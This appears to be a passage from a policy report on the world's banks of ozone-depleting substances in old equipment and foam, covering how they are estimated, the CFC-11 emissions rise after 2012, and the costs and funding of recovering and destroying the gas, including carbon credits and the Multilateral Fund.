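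They also raised production while keeping the model lifetimes. Raising it by 5 per cent made the 2011 bank about 50 per cent larger, and raising it by 10 per cent made the bank about 100 per cent larger. These proportions match the round-number example, so the 2011 bank was about a tenth of all the CFC-11 ever made.

### Bottom-up: count the equipment

A bottom-up estimate calculates the bank separately for each kind of equipment. Analysts start with sales. If manufacturers sold a million refrigerators with 100 grams of CFC-12 in each, 100 tonnes went into the bank. For cooling equipment, analysts add the gas that technicians put in during servicing. They then subtract what has escaped, using release rates for each stage of the equipment's life: a loss at the factory, a small leak each year, and usually a larger loss at scrapping.

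To compare the result with the air, they also need the gas that went into sprays, solvents and similar uses. The task force took each year's reported consumption, subtracted the amounts that it had assigned to foam and cooling, and assumed that the remainder escaped the following year:

$$\text{Emissions}_t = \text{Foam}_t + \text{Cooling}_t + \text{Unassigned}_{t-1}$$

Governments reported consuming 39.1 kilotonnes of CFC-11 in 2002. Cooling accounted for 13.3 kilotonnes and foam for 10.7, which left 15.0 unassigned. In 2003, foam released 19.8 kilotonnes and cooling equipment 12.9. Adding the unassigned 15.0 gives total emissions of 47.7 kilotonnes, but air measurements implied almost twice as much.

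The count depends first on knowing who bought the gas. The chemical industry's survey split sales by use but left out most factories in developing countries, and its coverage fell from 85 per cent of reported CFC-11 production in 1989 to 12 per cent in 2003. Governments' reports to UNEP covered nearly everyone but did not record uses. By the early 2000s, analysts had to infer from equipment sales and local knowledge where most of the new CFC-11 was going.

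These inferences could be badly wrong. The 2005 report put demand for CFC-12 in cooling equipment at about 130 kilotonnes in 2002, although reported world consumption was only 50. A year later the analysts cut their figure to 69. They had misjudged how much gas American car air conditioners held, how long the systems lasted and how much garages recovered, and had assumed that commercial refrigeration in China was growing faster than it was. They also found more old CFC-11 chillers in developing countries than they had allowed for, which raised their figure for CFC-11 demand from 5.8 to 13.3 kilotonnes.

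Sometimes the official data were wrong. According to the count, foam makers used 40 kilotonnes of HCFC-141b in 1993, but governments reported total consumption of 25 kilotonnes. Because of this difference, the formula gave negative emissions for 1994, which is impossible. TEAP blamed under-reporting, because many governments were still finding out who made and used HCFCs in their countries. Reported worldwide consumption of CFC-11 from 1989 to 2004 also exceeded reported production by about 70 kilotonnes, although the two should be equal because imports and exports cancel out.

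Release rates are another weak point. An older industry model assumed that rigid foam lost 10 per cent of its gas in the first year and 4.5 per cent a year after that. Most specialists came to think this was far too high, and lower rates give larger estimates of the bank. Most models also assume that all machines of the same age are retired in the same year, but some people keep a refrigerator for 10 years and others for 30. This assumption matters most for foam, because much of its gas escapes at disposal.

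Despite these faults, a count doesn't magnify its errors as the subtraction does. If analysts overstate foam sales by 20 per cent, their estimate of the foam bank will be about 20 per cent too large.

### The 2006 attempt to reconcile them

At their December 2005 meeting in Dakar, the treaty's parties asked TEAP to work with the World Meteorological Organization and the treaty's scientific panel to find out why the estimates differed. The ten-member task force included people who modelled foam and refrigeration and people who measured the air. It covered two CFCs and three HCFCs but ran out of time for halons and carbon tetrachloride.

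It compared annual emissions from 1990 to 2003. For most of the gases, the two methods agreed within their margins of error. Their estimates of total CFC-12 emissions over the period differed by less than 4 per cent.

CFC-11 was the exception. The air measurements implied that 628 kilotonnes more had escaped than the count could explain, but the range, from −98 to 1,490, includes zero, so the two methods may not disagree. According to the tables in TEAP's report, factories made about 1,170 kilotonnes of CFC-11 from 1991 to 2003, while the air measurements put emissions at about 1,590. On these central figures, the bank should have shrunk by about 420 kilotonnes, but in the count it grew by about 220.

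The task force considered three explanations:

- **Foam leaks faster than the models assume.** The physical evidence was against this. Researchers in Japan had cut samples from the foam in old buildings and found about as much CFC-11 as expected, and tests on old refrigerators gave similar results. Faster leaks would also have needed an implausibly large amount of gas. If foam had supplied all the missing emissions, the bank in the industry's older model would have been empty by 1998.
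- **Some uses were missing from the data.** Technicians had flushed refrigeration systems with CFC-11 far more often than anyone had thought, though governments may already have included this gas in their reports. Makers of soft foam in developing countries may also have used more than the data showed.
- **CFC-11 lasts longer in the air than 45 years.** This would lower the emissions calculated from the air. To close the gap, the lifetime would have to be about 65 years (range 52 to 88). Only one of ten models gave a lifetime above 65, and an independent estimate from samples of the stratosphere was 41. The task force therefore thought it unlikely that the lifetime explained the whole gap.

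The longer lifetime is the best-supported explanation, though only a partial one. Lickley and colleagues note that later modelling of the stratosphere supported it, and NOAA's 2022 figure is 52 years, the bottom of the range the task force needed.

Agreement on emissions does not prove that the counted banks are the right size, because emissions of 20 kilotonnes a year could come from a 2,000-kilotonne bank leaking 1 per cent a year or a 500-kilotonne bank leaking 4 per cent. The foam samples are better evidence for large banks because they show that old foam still holds its gas. But they came from a small number of buildings and appliances, and the task force wanted more work on how countries used CFC-11 before drawing conclusions about the size of the bank.

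After 2006, the scientific assessments switched to starting from the counted bank for 2008 and running the two bank equations forward. An error in the lifetime could then build up only from 2008, not from the start of production. Researchers later combined both methods in a single statistical model.

### What governments made of the estimates

Small estimates of banks contributed to forecasts of a faster ozone recovery. Scientists track recovery with a measure that adds up the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, with extra weight for bromine. The 2006 scientific assessment projected that this measure would return to its 1980 level outside the polar regions in 2049, about five years later than in the previous assessment, mainly because of larger estimated banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and higher expected production of HCFC-22. Governments relying on the earlier assessment would therefore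 have expected a faster recovery and had less reason to worry about old equipment, though it is hard to show that the small estimates led any government to leave banks alone.

The 2006 assessment also estimated how much of the future chlorine and bromine load governments could avoid if they stopped every emission from a given source at the end of that year:

| Substances | Stop all emissions from new production | Stop all emissions from existing banks |
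|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 0.3% | 11% |
| Halons | 0.5% | 14% |
| HCFCs | 12% | 4% |

By this measure, further cuts in CFC and halon production would achieve almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining gains would come from the banks. These are upper limits, since nobody could collect every refrigerator and wall panel in the world.

In Dakar, after the count had made the banks look large, the parties had noted TEAP's conclusion, in a supplement to the 2005 report, that measures on banks would have "limited impact on ozone layer recovery". The release rates help to explain this conclusion. By the task force's figures, CFC-12 in cooling equipment was escaping at about 20 per cent a year, which left little time to collect it. CFC-11 in foam was escaping at only about 1 per cent a year, well below the nearly 3 per cent that the IPCC's projection implied, so it did little damage in any one year.

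The same decision recorded a different argument from the treaty's ozone research managers, that action on banks could significantly reduce greenhouse gases as well as protect ozone. The parties asked for an expert workshop, held in July 2006, to list practical measures with their full costs and climate benefits. They invited the secretariat of the UN climate convention to observe.

By 2009 the climate argument was prominent. *Future Needs in Ozone Layer Protection* (Miller and Batchelor, 2009) put the banks at about 16.7 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It was written for the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that helped former Eastern bloc countries phase out ODS. The study cited TEAP's estimate that more than a billion tonnes were escaping each year, enough to cancel out the cuts expected from 2008 to 2012 under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force.

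The banks held an estimated 2.9 million tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential (ODP), about 42 times the world's reported consumption in 2007. In July 2009 the parties discussed how to collect and destroy the gas and what information they still lacked. Miller and Batchelor scaled down the global total to get a rough estimate of up to 500,500 weighted tonnes for the 19 former Eastern bloc countries in their study. They advised that a reliable figure would require each country to survey its own equipment.

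## 2008–2026: Paying to recover and destroy banks

In November 2008, the parties adopted decision XX/7, which authorised pilot projects to collect, store and destroy old gas. They also asked TEAP to compare the costs and benefits of destroying banks with those of recycling them, and arranged a meeting with possible funders such as the World Bank.

Until then, the Multilateral Fund had little reason to pay for destroying banks, because no treaty obligation covered them. Someone has to pay to recover, transport and destroy the gas, and the owner of a discarded refrigerator gets nothing for it. Governments have sought the money from the Fund, carbon markets and the companies that sell refrigerant.

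### Low, medium and high effort

*Environmentally Sound Management of Banks of Ozone-Depleting Substances*, an interim report published by a TEAP task force in June 2009, estimated the banks as of 2010, the earliest year anyone could act on the findings. It divided the reachable gas into low, medium and high effort, based on equipment type and local population density.

The amount of gas in each unit and the local population density both matter because the gas is spread so thinly. At 100 grams each, it takes 10,000 refrigerators to yield a tonne of CFC-12, but only ten industrial cooling plants that hold 100 kilograms each. Refrigerators are also easier to collect in a city than across a thinly populated countryside. Much of the high-effort bank was in insulating foam still in use, and workers can't draw gas out of foam with a hose and a cylinder. The task force found so little experience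 of recovering this gas that it concentrated on estimating costs for the other two categories.

Dividing its cost totals by its tonnages gives an average cost per kilogram:

| Region | Low effort (kt) | Cost per kg | Medium effort (kt) | Cost per kg | High effort (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 800 | $20–33 | 563 | $80–105 | 1,848 |
| Developing countries | 747 | $36–47 | 900 | $49–64 | 501 |
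| World | 1,547 | $27–40 | 1,463 | $61–80 | 2,349 |

Low-effort gas therefore cost about $27,000 to $40,000 a tonne, and medium-effort gas about twice as much. Managing all the low- and medium-effort gas would have cost $132 billion to $179 billion over several decades.

The costs behind these averages vary widely by type of equipment. At $40 a kilogram, collecting and destroying the 100 grams of refrigerant in a household refrigerator would have to cost $4 or less, which would hardly pay for the trip. Recovering the gas in the refrigerator's foam as well would spread that cost over more gas. Large cooling systems must therefore lower the average. Mercado and Brack, writing for EIA in 2026, recommend starting with commercial and industrial systems in cities and leaving homes and rural areas until later. The task force described its cost data as largely anecdotal, particularly for commercial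 refrigeration and air conditioning.

HCFCs made up 77 per cent of the low-effort bank. CFCs, which do far more damage per tonne, made up only 18 per cent, or 285 kilotonnes. About 60 per cent of the reachable CFCs were in the high-effort category.

### The gas that was easiest to reach was escaping fastest

A machine's refrigerant can be destroyed only if someone collects it before or when the machine is scrapped. The task force expected work on banks to continue until at least 2050, but expected most of the CFCs to escape before the HCFCs.

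If the 285 kilotonnes of low-effort CFCs in 2010 had shrunk by 13 to 20 per cent a year, the rates given earlier for CFCs in cooling equipment, between 93 and 142 kilotonnes would have remained in 2015 and between 8 and 31 in 2026. The calculation is rough because not all of this gas was in cooling equipment, but it shows how much of it could be lost during a 16-year delay.

In a July 2009 briefing, the Environmental Investigation Agency warned that about 6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent would escape from refrigeration and air conditioning by 2015. Two months earlier, Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed an amendment that would have required developed countries to recover and destroy a set percentage of their banks in certain sectors. The Multilateral Fund would have paid for a similar programme in developing countries. The parties did not adopt the amendment.

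### What the Multilateral Fund's projects collected

By 2009 the Fund had already financed at least 100 projects that supplied equipment and training for recovering and recycling refrigerant. According to EIA, 11 developing countries had reported recovering only 23 tonnes out of 4,275, or about 0.5 per cent.

EIA took this figure from a 2006 expert report to the Fund's Executive Committee and calls the evidence anecdotal. The 4,275 tonnes were ODS "used in easily recoverable refrigeration equipment", which could mean the gas inside the machines or the gas technicians put into them over some period. If it means the gas inside, a low share is less surprising, because most machines were still running and their owners had no reason to empty them. Eleven countries are also a small sample. The figure is good evidence that the projects recovered very little gas, but it isn't a recovery rate for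 scrapped equipment.

Prices probably explain part of the failure. Until production ended in 2010, a technician in a developing country could buy new CFCs cheaply and had little reason to clean old gas. EIA expected this to change and cited an estimate that CFC equipment would need up to 30,000 tonnes for servicing after the deadline, falling to 3,000 tonnes by 2015. But gas recovered for this market mostly goes back into machines that leak.

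The pilot projects under decision XX/7 were also meant to test destruction and to find out which gas a country could recover, what it would cost and how to verify that the gas had been destroyed. By July 2009 only six of 37 proposed pilots had received funding.

Twenty countries had commercial plants using approved destruction technologies, and Japan alone had about 82 plants in 2006, so a lack of plants was not the main obstacle. EIA estimated that destruction cost $2 to $13 a kilogram, averaging about $7. That is roughly a fifth of TEAP's average cost for low-effort gas, so most of the cost lies in finding, extracting and transporting the gas.

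### Carbon credits

A project can earn a carbon credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent it keeps from being released, then sell the credit to a company that wants to offset its own emissions. ODS are such strong greenhouse gases that destroying a small amount can earn many credits.

TEAP's task force thought this could pay for most of the work. It calculated that a carbon price of about $15 a tonne would cover the low-effort banks and that the medium-effort banks would need more than $35. The calculation depends on the gas's GWP:

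$$\text{Income per kg} = \text{carbon price} \times \frac{\text{GWP}}{1000}$$

Using the 2022 GWPs from the first section, and assuming a full credit for every kilogram destroyed, the income would be:

| Gas | At $15 per tonne of CO2 | At $35 per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | $188 per kg | $438 per kg |
| Halon-1301 | $111 | $260 |
| CFC-11 | $96 | $224 |
| HCFC-22 | $29 | $67 |

Revenue from HCFC-22 only just covers the lower end of the cost range in each case, so the task force's prices are about right for a bank that is mostly HCFCs. Revenue from CFC-12 would be several times its average collection cost.

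The Ozone Secretariat was more cautious in a May 2009 report on funding, which EIA summarised. Projects usually receive credits only after destroying the gas, so credits can't pay for the trucks and equipment needed at the start. Carbon prices also fluctuate. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, the largest market for credits from developing countries, would have had to change its rules to admit ODS.

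Other programmes do issue credits for destroying ODS, including the Climate Action Reserve, an American registry of carbon projects, and California's offset programme. California lets companies use these credits to meet part of a legal duty to cut emissions, and many other buyers purchase credits voluntarily. Verra, the largest voluntary registry, published version 2.0 of VM0016, its method for ODS, in December 2025.

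#### Would the gas have escaped anyway?

A credit represents a real reduction only if the gas would otherwise have escaped, a condition called additionality. To calculate credits, a programme has to assume a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the project.

Suppose a project destroys one tonne of CFC-12 over a ten-year accounting period. The number of credits depends almost entirely on the baseline:

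| What would have happened to the gas | Share released in ten years | Credits for one tonne |
|---|---|---|
| A scrapyard would have vented it | 100% | 12,500 |
| A technician would have put it into a machine that leaks 10% a year | 65% | 8,140 |
| It would have stayed in a sealed cylinder | 0% | 0 |

Nobody can observe which of these would have happened, and the seller earns most by claiming the first. The second case is even more complicated because the owner of the leaking machine will buy a different refrigerant, whose emissions should be subtracted from the total.

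Mercado and Brack argue that even a genuine credit leaves the climate no better off, because its buyer emits a tonne in place of the one avoided. They are right about the climate, but the ozone layer still benefits. The destroyed CFC can no longer reach the stratosphere, and the buyer's extra emissions are usually carbon dioxide, which contains no chlorine.

Destruction can also be counted twice, because the treaty lets governments subtract destroyed gas from their production. Suppose a country at its HFC limit destroys 100 tonnes of HFC-134a and sells 147,000 credits. It may then make another 100 tonnes, most of which will eventually escape, while the buyers use the credits to offset 147,000 tonnes of their own carbon dioxide emissions. Mercado and Brack recommend that countries not subtract destroyed gas if they sell credits for it in international markets.

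#### Making gas in order to destroy it

At a carbon price of $15, destroying a kilogram of CFC-12 would earn more than 40 times the 1997 price of new CFCs in India or Mexico. EIA, which had investigated the illegal CFC trade for years, warned that factories able to switch between HCFCs and CFCs might make CFCs illegally and sell them for destruction.

TEAP thought governments could prevent this by tracing waste gas through permits. It was most concerned about factories that still lawfully made ODS as feedstock for other chemicals, since they could divert some of their output. A tracing system would have to rely on documents to distinguish old gas from new, a weakness that smugglers exploited in the 1990s.

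Credits can also reward delay. If a government makes destruction compulsory, projects in that country no longer count as additional, so a government that earns money from credits has a reason to postpone the law. Owners have a similar reason to store gas until the price of credits rises. Mercado and Brack list stockpiling and delayed action among the risks.

#### Destroying gas that someone still needs

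The task force's most accurate warning was about halon. The task force had "substantial concern" that gas needed for later use would be among the most lucrative to destroy, and suggested a permit scheme to ensure that only surplus gas qualified for funding. The parties identified the same problem in their 2025 decision on halon-1301.

The same calculation applies to refrigerants. TEAP expected most programmes to collect whatever gas a type of equipment contained, with little chance to select particular substances. Mercado and Brack expect developers to take only the gases with the highest GWPs and leave the rest for the host country. Both could be right at different stages, since crews emptying refrigerators can't easily choose which gases they collect, but buyers can choose among labelled cylinders in a warehouse.

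#### The disagreement today

Mercado and Brack conclude that voluntary markets should not be used to finance managing banks. They would allow trading between governments under the Paris Agreement, but only on strict conditions. Besides the accounting rule, the host country would have to choose what to destroy, credits would be given only for destruction, and investors would have to help build permanent destruction capacity.

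Japan takes a more favourable view. According to *MOP37 Side Event*, a page about a November 2025 discussion, a Japanese official said the country's Joint Crediting Mechanism produces "highly credible" credits because its measurement and verification are strict. Japan runs the mechanism, so this is not an independent assessment. Good measurement can prove that a furnace destroyed a tonne of gas, but not what would have happened to the gas otherwise.

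### Charging the companies that sell refrigerant

Extended producer responsibility makes companies pay for their products after customers have finished with them. Japan requires producers to take back old home appliances and vehicles. Australia's refrigerant industry set up a body called Refrigerant Reclaim Australia, which funds collection with a levy on imports. Regulation now requires importers to arrange end-of-life treatment, so they can't avoid the cost by staying out of a scheme.

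Under New Zealand's emissions trading system, importers of HFCs must surrender emission units, and the revenue pays for a programme that buys back used gas for destruction. The programme also pays technicians a bounty for returning refrigerant.

The timing of the charge affects what owners do. A fee at disposal gives them a reason to dump an old machine, while a deposit included in the purchase price gives them a reason to return the machine or its gas to get their money back. A levy on imports does neither, but it provides money to pay technicians for what they collect.

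An import levy raises less money as a phase-out reduces imports, unless the rate goes up. Suppose a country imports 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, and recovering and destroying 200 tonnes of old gas costs $25 a kilogram. The programme costs $5 million, so the levy has to be $5 on each kilogram imported. If imports then fall by 80 per cent, as they eventually would under the Kigali Amendment, the levy has to rise to $25 to pay for the same amount of old gas. For CFCs, which nobody can lawfully import any more, the money has to come from buyers of other refrigerants.

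Mercado and Brack say these programmes achieve high recovery rates where participation is compulsory and funding is stable. They expect much lower rates worldwide, and their estimate assumes that countries recover 15 to 25 per cent of the gas in decommissioned equipment, which they say matches recent experience. At that rate, countries would collect 37,500 to 100,000 tonnes a year for $0.7 billion to $3 billion.

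They calculate that this would cost $2.50 per tonne of CO2-equivalent avoided for a gas with a GWP of 10,000 and $16.67 for one with a GWP of 1,500. Both figures imply $25 per kilogram, close to TEAP's 2009 low-effort average. European companies paid about $88 per tonne for emission allowances in December 2025, so recovery is cheap compared with much of what governments already pay for.

Even so, the programme's 100,000 tonnes a year would be less than 2 per cent of the refrigerant bank, which TEAP estimates at around 6 million tonnes for 2022. Mercado and Brack's own figures for emissions and banks imply that 6 to 12 per cent of the banks' warming effect escapes each year.

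### The 2027–2029 budget

Developing countries depend more on the Multilateral Fund because many lack the customs records, collection centres and trained technicians that a levy scheme needs. The Fund has supported 10,363 projects in 144 countries since 1991, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The Fund's latest budget is much smaller than the previous one.

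| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with any interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | $500 million | $40 million | $540 million |
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $526 million | $439 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

The figures to 2026 come from TEAP. Those for 2027–2029, which the parties agreed in Kigali in November 2026, come from allAfrica. New contributions are the lowest since the Fund's initial $240 million for 1991–1993, in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

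TEAP had estimated in May that developing countries would need $1,282 million to $1,755 million. It issued a supplement in September, and by the Kigali meeting its range was $1,230 million to $1,692 million, allAfrica reported. The agreed total covers 41 to 57 per cent of the later estimate. EIA had recommended a sum comparable to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

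#### How much can go to banks

The parties have not reserved a share of the budget for banks. TEAP's May estimate also included no specific sum for managing refrigerant from installation to disposal, because the Executive Committee had not decided whether or how to fund it. The budget therefore falls short of what is needed to meet the treaty's binding limits on new HCFCs and HFCs, even if nothing is spent on collecting old gas.

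On the May figures, HCFC work would need at least $451 million, and the Fund's standing costs, including support for national ozone offices, another $129 million. That leaves $115 million of the $695 million for HFC work, which TEAP estimated would need at least $702 million. The Executive Committee can postpone projects or approve cheaper ones, so its actual spending may differ. But plans for banks will have to compete for money with projects that countries need to comply with the treaty.

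The Fund's HCFC and HFC plans already help with banks by paying for technician training and basic recovery machines. In July 2026 the United Nations Industrial Development Organization announced that a newly approved project in Morocco would include a national centre for reclaiming refrigerant, with industry paying part of the cost (Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*). TEAP says collection networks, large reclamation plants and destruction remain "insufficiently addressed".

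Its cost estimates suggest that the central facilities would be fairly cheap:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Recovery tools for one technician | $1,500–1,600 |
| Online market for recovered gas, one country | $10,000, plus $250 a year per technician |
| Preparing one country to export used gas lawfully | $51,300 |
| One reclamation centre | $140,000 on average |
| Adapting one cement kiln to destroy refrigerant | $50,000–100,000 |

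If all 144 countries bought one of each of the last four items, the total would be at most about $43 million, not counting technicians' annual fees. Many small countries would do better to share a centre or a kiln. Tools for every 100,000 technicians would cost $150 million to $160 million, more than a fifth of the whole budget. These figures leave out operating costs, including paying technicians enough to bring the gas back.

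#### National inventories

The Fund is now paying for the surveys that Miller and Batchelor recommended in 2009. Developing countries can get money under decision 91/66 of its Executive Committee to prepare an inventory of used or unwanted controlled substances and a plan for collecting, transporting and disposing of them. Countries have to consider recycling, reclamation and affordable destruction in their plans. The deputy head of UNEP said at the Kigali meeting that the Fund was helping 127 developing countries to manage such substances.

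Unlike a global estimate, an inventory can show where the gas is and how much of it is worth collecting, but it doesn't pay for collection. When TEAP wrote its May 2026 report, its task force had not seen any of the proposed plans, so it could not estimate their cost.

In decision 97/89, the Executive Committee urged the agencies running the surveys to finish them as soon as feasible. It also asked its Secretariat to draft options and cost guidelines for funding the plans. The Committee will consider them at its 100th meeting in 2027, and TEAP expects no decision on a funding window before then. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the parties adopted a decision at their November 2025 meeting on a study of how much used and unwanted gas exists and what to do with it. The parties had asked TEAP similar questions 17 years earlier, in decision XX/7.

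## 2018–2026: Unexpected CFC-11 emissions and new estimates of the old banks

Countries have not finished their inventories, so estimates of the world's banks still depend on production records and measurements of the air. In 2018, scientists using such measurements reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen after 2012, although the treaty required every country to end production by 2010. The extra emissions broke the treaty only if they came from new production rather than from old foam.

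### The rise after 2012

Once production stops, emissions from a bank should fall every year, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues found that CFC-11 emissions had risen. In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (2021), Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from a second measuring network and a shorter atmospheric lifetime for the gas.

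| CFC-11 | Montzka's team, 2018 | Lickley's team, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in the air (years) | 57.5 | 49.1 |
| Average emissions, 2002–2012 (kt a year) | 54 | 66.6 |
| Average emissions, 2014–2016 (kt a year) | 67 | 77.6 |
| Rise (kt a year) | 13 ± 5 | 10.9 (10.1 to 11.8) |

The two teams disagree much more about the level of emissions than about the rise. With roughly 5,000 kilotonnes of CFC-11 in the air, shortening its assumed lifetime from 57.5 to 49.1 years adds about 15 kilotonnes to each year's emissions estimate. The increase is nearly the same before and after 2012, so it has little effect on the estimated rise.

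In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used air measurements to trace part of the rise to eastern China. They estimated that the region released 7 ± 3 kilotonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That is between half and two-thirds of the global rise, though the regional and global estimates don't cover exactly the same periods. Three studies in 2021 also found CFC-11 coming from eastern Asia.

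Emissions then fell again. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment included unexpected production only up to 2018. The illegal emissions had ended by the time the assessment came out in January 2023, according to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*.

### A model that combines both ways of measuring banks

When the rise became known, illegal production was only one possible cause. *The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) lists three others: old equipment might have been releasing more than the assessments had calculated, air movements might have varied, or the assumed atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 might have been wrong.

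To test the first of these, scientists needed to know how much CFC-11 was still in equipment and foam and how fast it was escaping. The top-down subtraction was too fragile to show this on its own, so in 2020 Lickley and colleagues combined it with the bottom-up count in a Bayesian model. This kind of model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, then gives more weight to the values that fit the observations. Theirs works in five steps.

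1. **Set a range for past production.** They started from the reported figures and assumed that the true ones were probably higher, since some producers may never have reported. For each year,

$$\text{True production} = \text{reported production} \times (0.95 + B \times X)$$

Here *X* is a random number with a median of 1, and *B* is 0.2 before 1989 and 0.1 afterwards. The typical value is therefore 15 per cent above the reported figure before 1989 and 5 per cent above it afterwards.

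2. **Set a range for the release rates.** They did this for each kind of equipment, using an earlier count by industry specialists. Closed-cell foam, for example, loses about 3.66 per cent of its gas a year. Spray cans and solvents release half of their CFC-11 in the year of production and the other half in the next.

3. **Simulate many possible histories.** The computer picks one value for each unknown and runs the two bank equations forward from 1955. It does this a million times, and each run gives a complete history of the bank and its emissions.

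4. **Compare each history with the air.** The team calculated actual emissions for 1981 to 2016 from measured concentrations and an assumed lifetime. The closer a history comes to these emissions, the more weight it gets.

5. **Draw a new sample.** The computer draws 100,000 histories from the million, favouring those with the most weight. The middle of this sample is the best estimate of the bank, and its spread is the uncertainty.

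The team repeated the whole procedure with different lifetimes, including a constant 45 years and the average of several models of the stratosphere.

A small example shows what the weighting can and can't do. Suppose production has stopped, and air measurements imply emissions of 60 kilotonnes this year with a standard error of 10. Take four histories that seemed equally likely beforehand:

| Bank (kt) | Release fraction | Emissions (kt) | Weight after the comparison |
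|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 49.7% |
| 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 120 | Almost 0 |

One year of measurements practically rules out the last two histories, but can't distinguish a small bank that leaks quickly from a large one that leaks slowly. After ten years the small bank would be releasing 32 kilotonnes a year and the large one 44, so a long series of measurements can tell them apart if nobody is adding new gas.

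### Larger banks, partly by assumption

The model's estimates of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 banks were much larger than the top-down estimates of the early 2000s and somewhat larger than the bottom-up counts. The 2018 scientific assessment had concluded that the CFC-12 bank was already empty. Lickley's team found that a substantial amount probably remained, and that it could account for the CFC-12 still entering the air.

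They also concluded that factories had made about 13 per cent more CFC-11 between 1955 and 2016 than earlier assessments assumed. But they had started by assuming that production before 1989, when factories made most of the CFC-11, was about 15 per cent above the reported figures. The measurements were therefore consistent with the higher production but provided little independent evidence for it. If the reported figures are right, the banks are probably smaller than this estimate.

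Lickley and her colleagues argue instead that their estimates of the banks are, if anything, too low. They think countries are unlikely to have produced less than they reported, and that the release fraction can't be much lower than the range the study allowed. When they raised their central assumptions about production and release rates by about 10 per cent, the estimates were moderately sensitive to production.

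### Why the bank made a breach hard to prove

On the reported production figures, the model could explain CFC-11 emissions up to 2012 but not the rise afterwards. That supported Montzka's conclusion that somebody had been making new gas. In 2021 Lickley and colleagues extended the model to estimate how much of the emissions had no lawful explanation:

$$\text{Unexplained emissions} = \text{total emissions} - \text{bank emissions}$$

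The results, in kilotonnes a year, are below. The figures are medians, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| Gas and period | Total | From banks | Unexplained (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, 2002–2012 | 66.6 | 66.2 | −1.0 (−11.8 to 11.8) |
| CFC-11, 2014–2016 | 77.6 | 54.4 | 23.2 (13.7 to 35.8) |
| CFC-12, 2002–2012 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 (−17.9 to 22.4) |
| CFC-12, 2014–2016 | 59.3 | 42.7 | 18.3 (−2.3 to 36.8) |
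| CFC-113, 2002–2012 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 3.3 (−1.3 to 7.8) |
| CFC-113, 2014–2016 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 7.8 (4.6 to 10.4) |

For 2002–2012, the best estimate of unexplained CFC-11 emissions is close to zero, but the range extends to nearly 12 kilotonnes a year, about as much as the whole rise that Montzka's team later detected. Factories could have released that much every year for a decade, and the emissions would have been indistinguishable from leaks from old equipment.

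The treaty's records could not show whether the emissions came from new production or old banks, because they leave out gas in equipment and foam. The timing revealed the new production, since emissions rose when emissions from a bank should have been falling. If someone had started making CFC-11 at a constant rate in 2002, the measurements would have been much harder to interpret.

The 23-kilotonne figure for 2014–2016 also depends on the team's assumption that the release fraction stayed constant after 2010. The true fraction may have been rising as people demolished old buildings. To account for all 23 kilotonnes, banks would have had to leak about 43 per cent faster than the model assumed, for instance 4.3 per cent a year instead of 3.

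Demolition explains the rise poorly, because buildings come down gradually and all over the world, whereas much of the rise happened within a few years in one region. It explains the later fall even less well, because old foam does not suddenly leak less. A higher release fraction could still account for some of the 23 kilotonnes.

This also affects how much of the blame falls on China. Lickley's team estimated that unexplained CFC-11 emissions were about 16 kilotonnes a year higher than the 7 that Rigby had traced to eastern China. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Rigby estimated how much the region's emissions had risen, while Lickley's 2021 figure covers everything above the expected leakage from a shrinking bank. The team thought there were probably other sources elsewhere, but accepted that eastern China could be the only one.

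### What the illegal production left behind

Much of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which will leak for decades. In their 2020 paper, Lickley and colleagues assumed that 21 per cent of new CFC-11 escapes in the year of production. At that rate, factories would have to make about 61 kilotonnes a year to release 13, and the other 48 would go into the bank. The model's upper limit on production rises steadily from zero in 2000 to 61 kilotonnes in 2012, and the model draws production at random between the reported figure and that limit.

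On average, this added about 140 kilotonnes to the CFC-11 bank. At a release rate of 3 per cent a year, the new foam would emit about 4 kilotonnes in the first year after production stopped. The team calculated that the extra gas would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer by a year if production ended in 2019. If production had continued for another decade, banks would have released up to 49 kilotonnes in 2030, compared with about 32 without any illegal production.

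The 140 kilotonnes is a guess that depends on how the gas was used as well as how much was made. If half of the new gas escaped in the first year, factories would have needed to make only 26 kilotonnes to release 13, and the other 13 would have gone into the bank each year, about a quarter as much. Nobody had reported the factories' production, and Lickley's team did not know how buyers had used the gas, so they treated every use as equally likely. After the 2022 assessment came out, Montzka said the size of China's addition to the banks was unknown, South Sudan News Agency reported. He thought a large addition could delay recovery by a few more years.

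### What destroying the banks could have achieved

Lickley and her colleagues used the 2020 model to compare three scenarios. In the first, nobody collects the banks, and they keep leaking at the 2016 rate. In the other two, governments destroy all the banks, in either 2020 or 2000, and CFC emissions stop from that year. The researchers measured recovery by the year when chlorine and bromine over Antarctica return to their 1980 level.

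| Scenario | Antarctic chlorine back at its 1980 level | CFC emissions, 2000–2100 (billion tonnes CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks left alone | 2080 | 34.2 |
| All banks destroyed in 2020 | 2074 | 25.1 |
| All banks destroyed in 2000 | 2067 | 0 |

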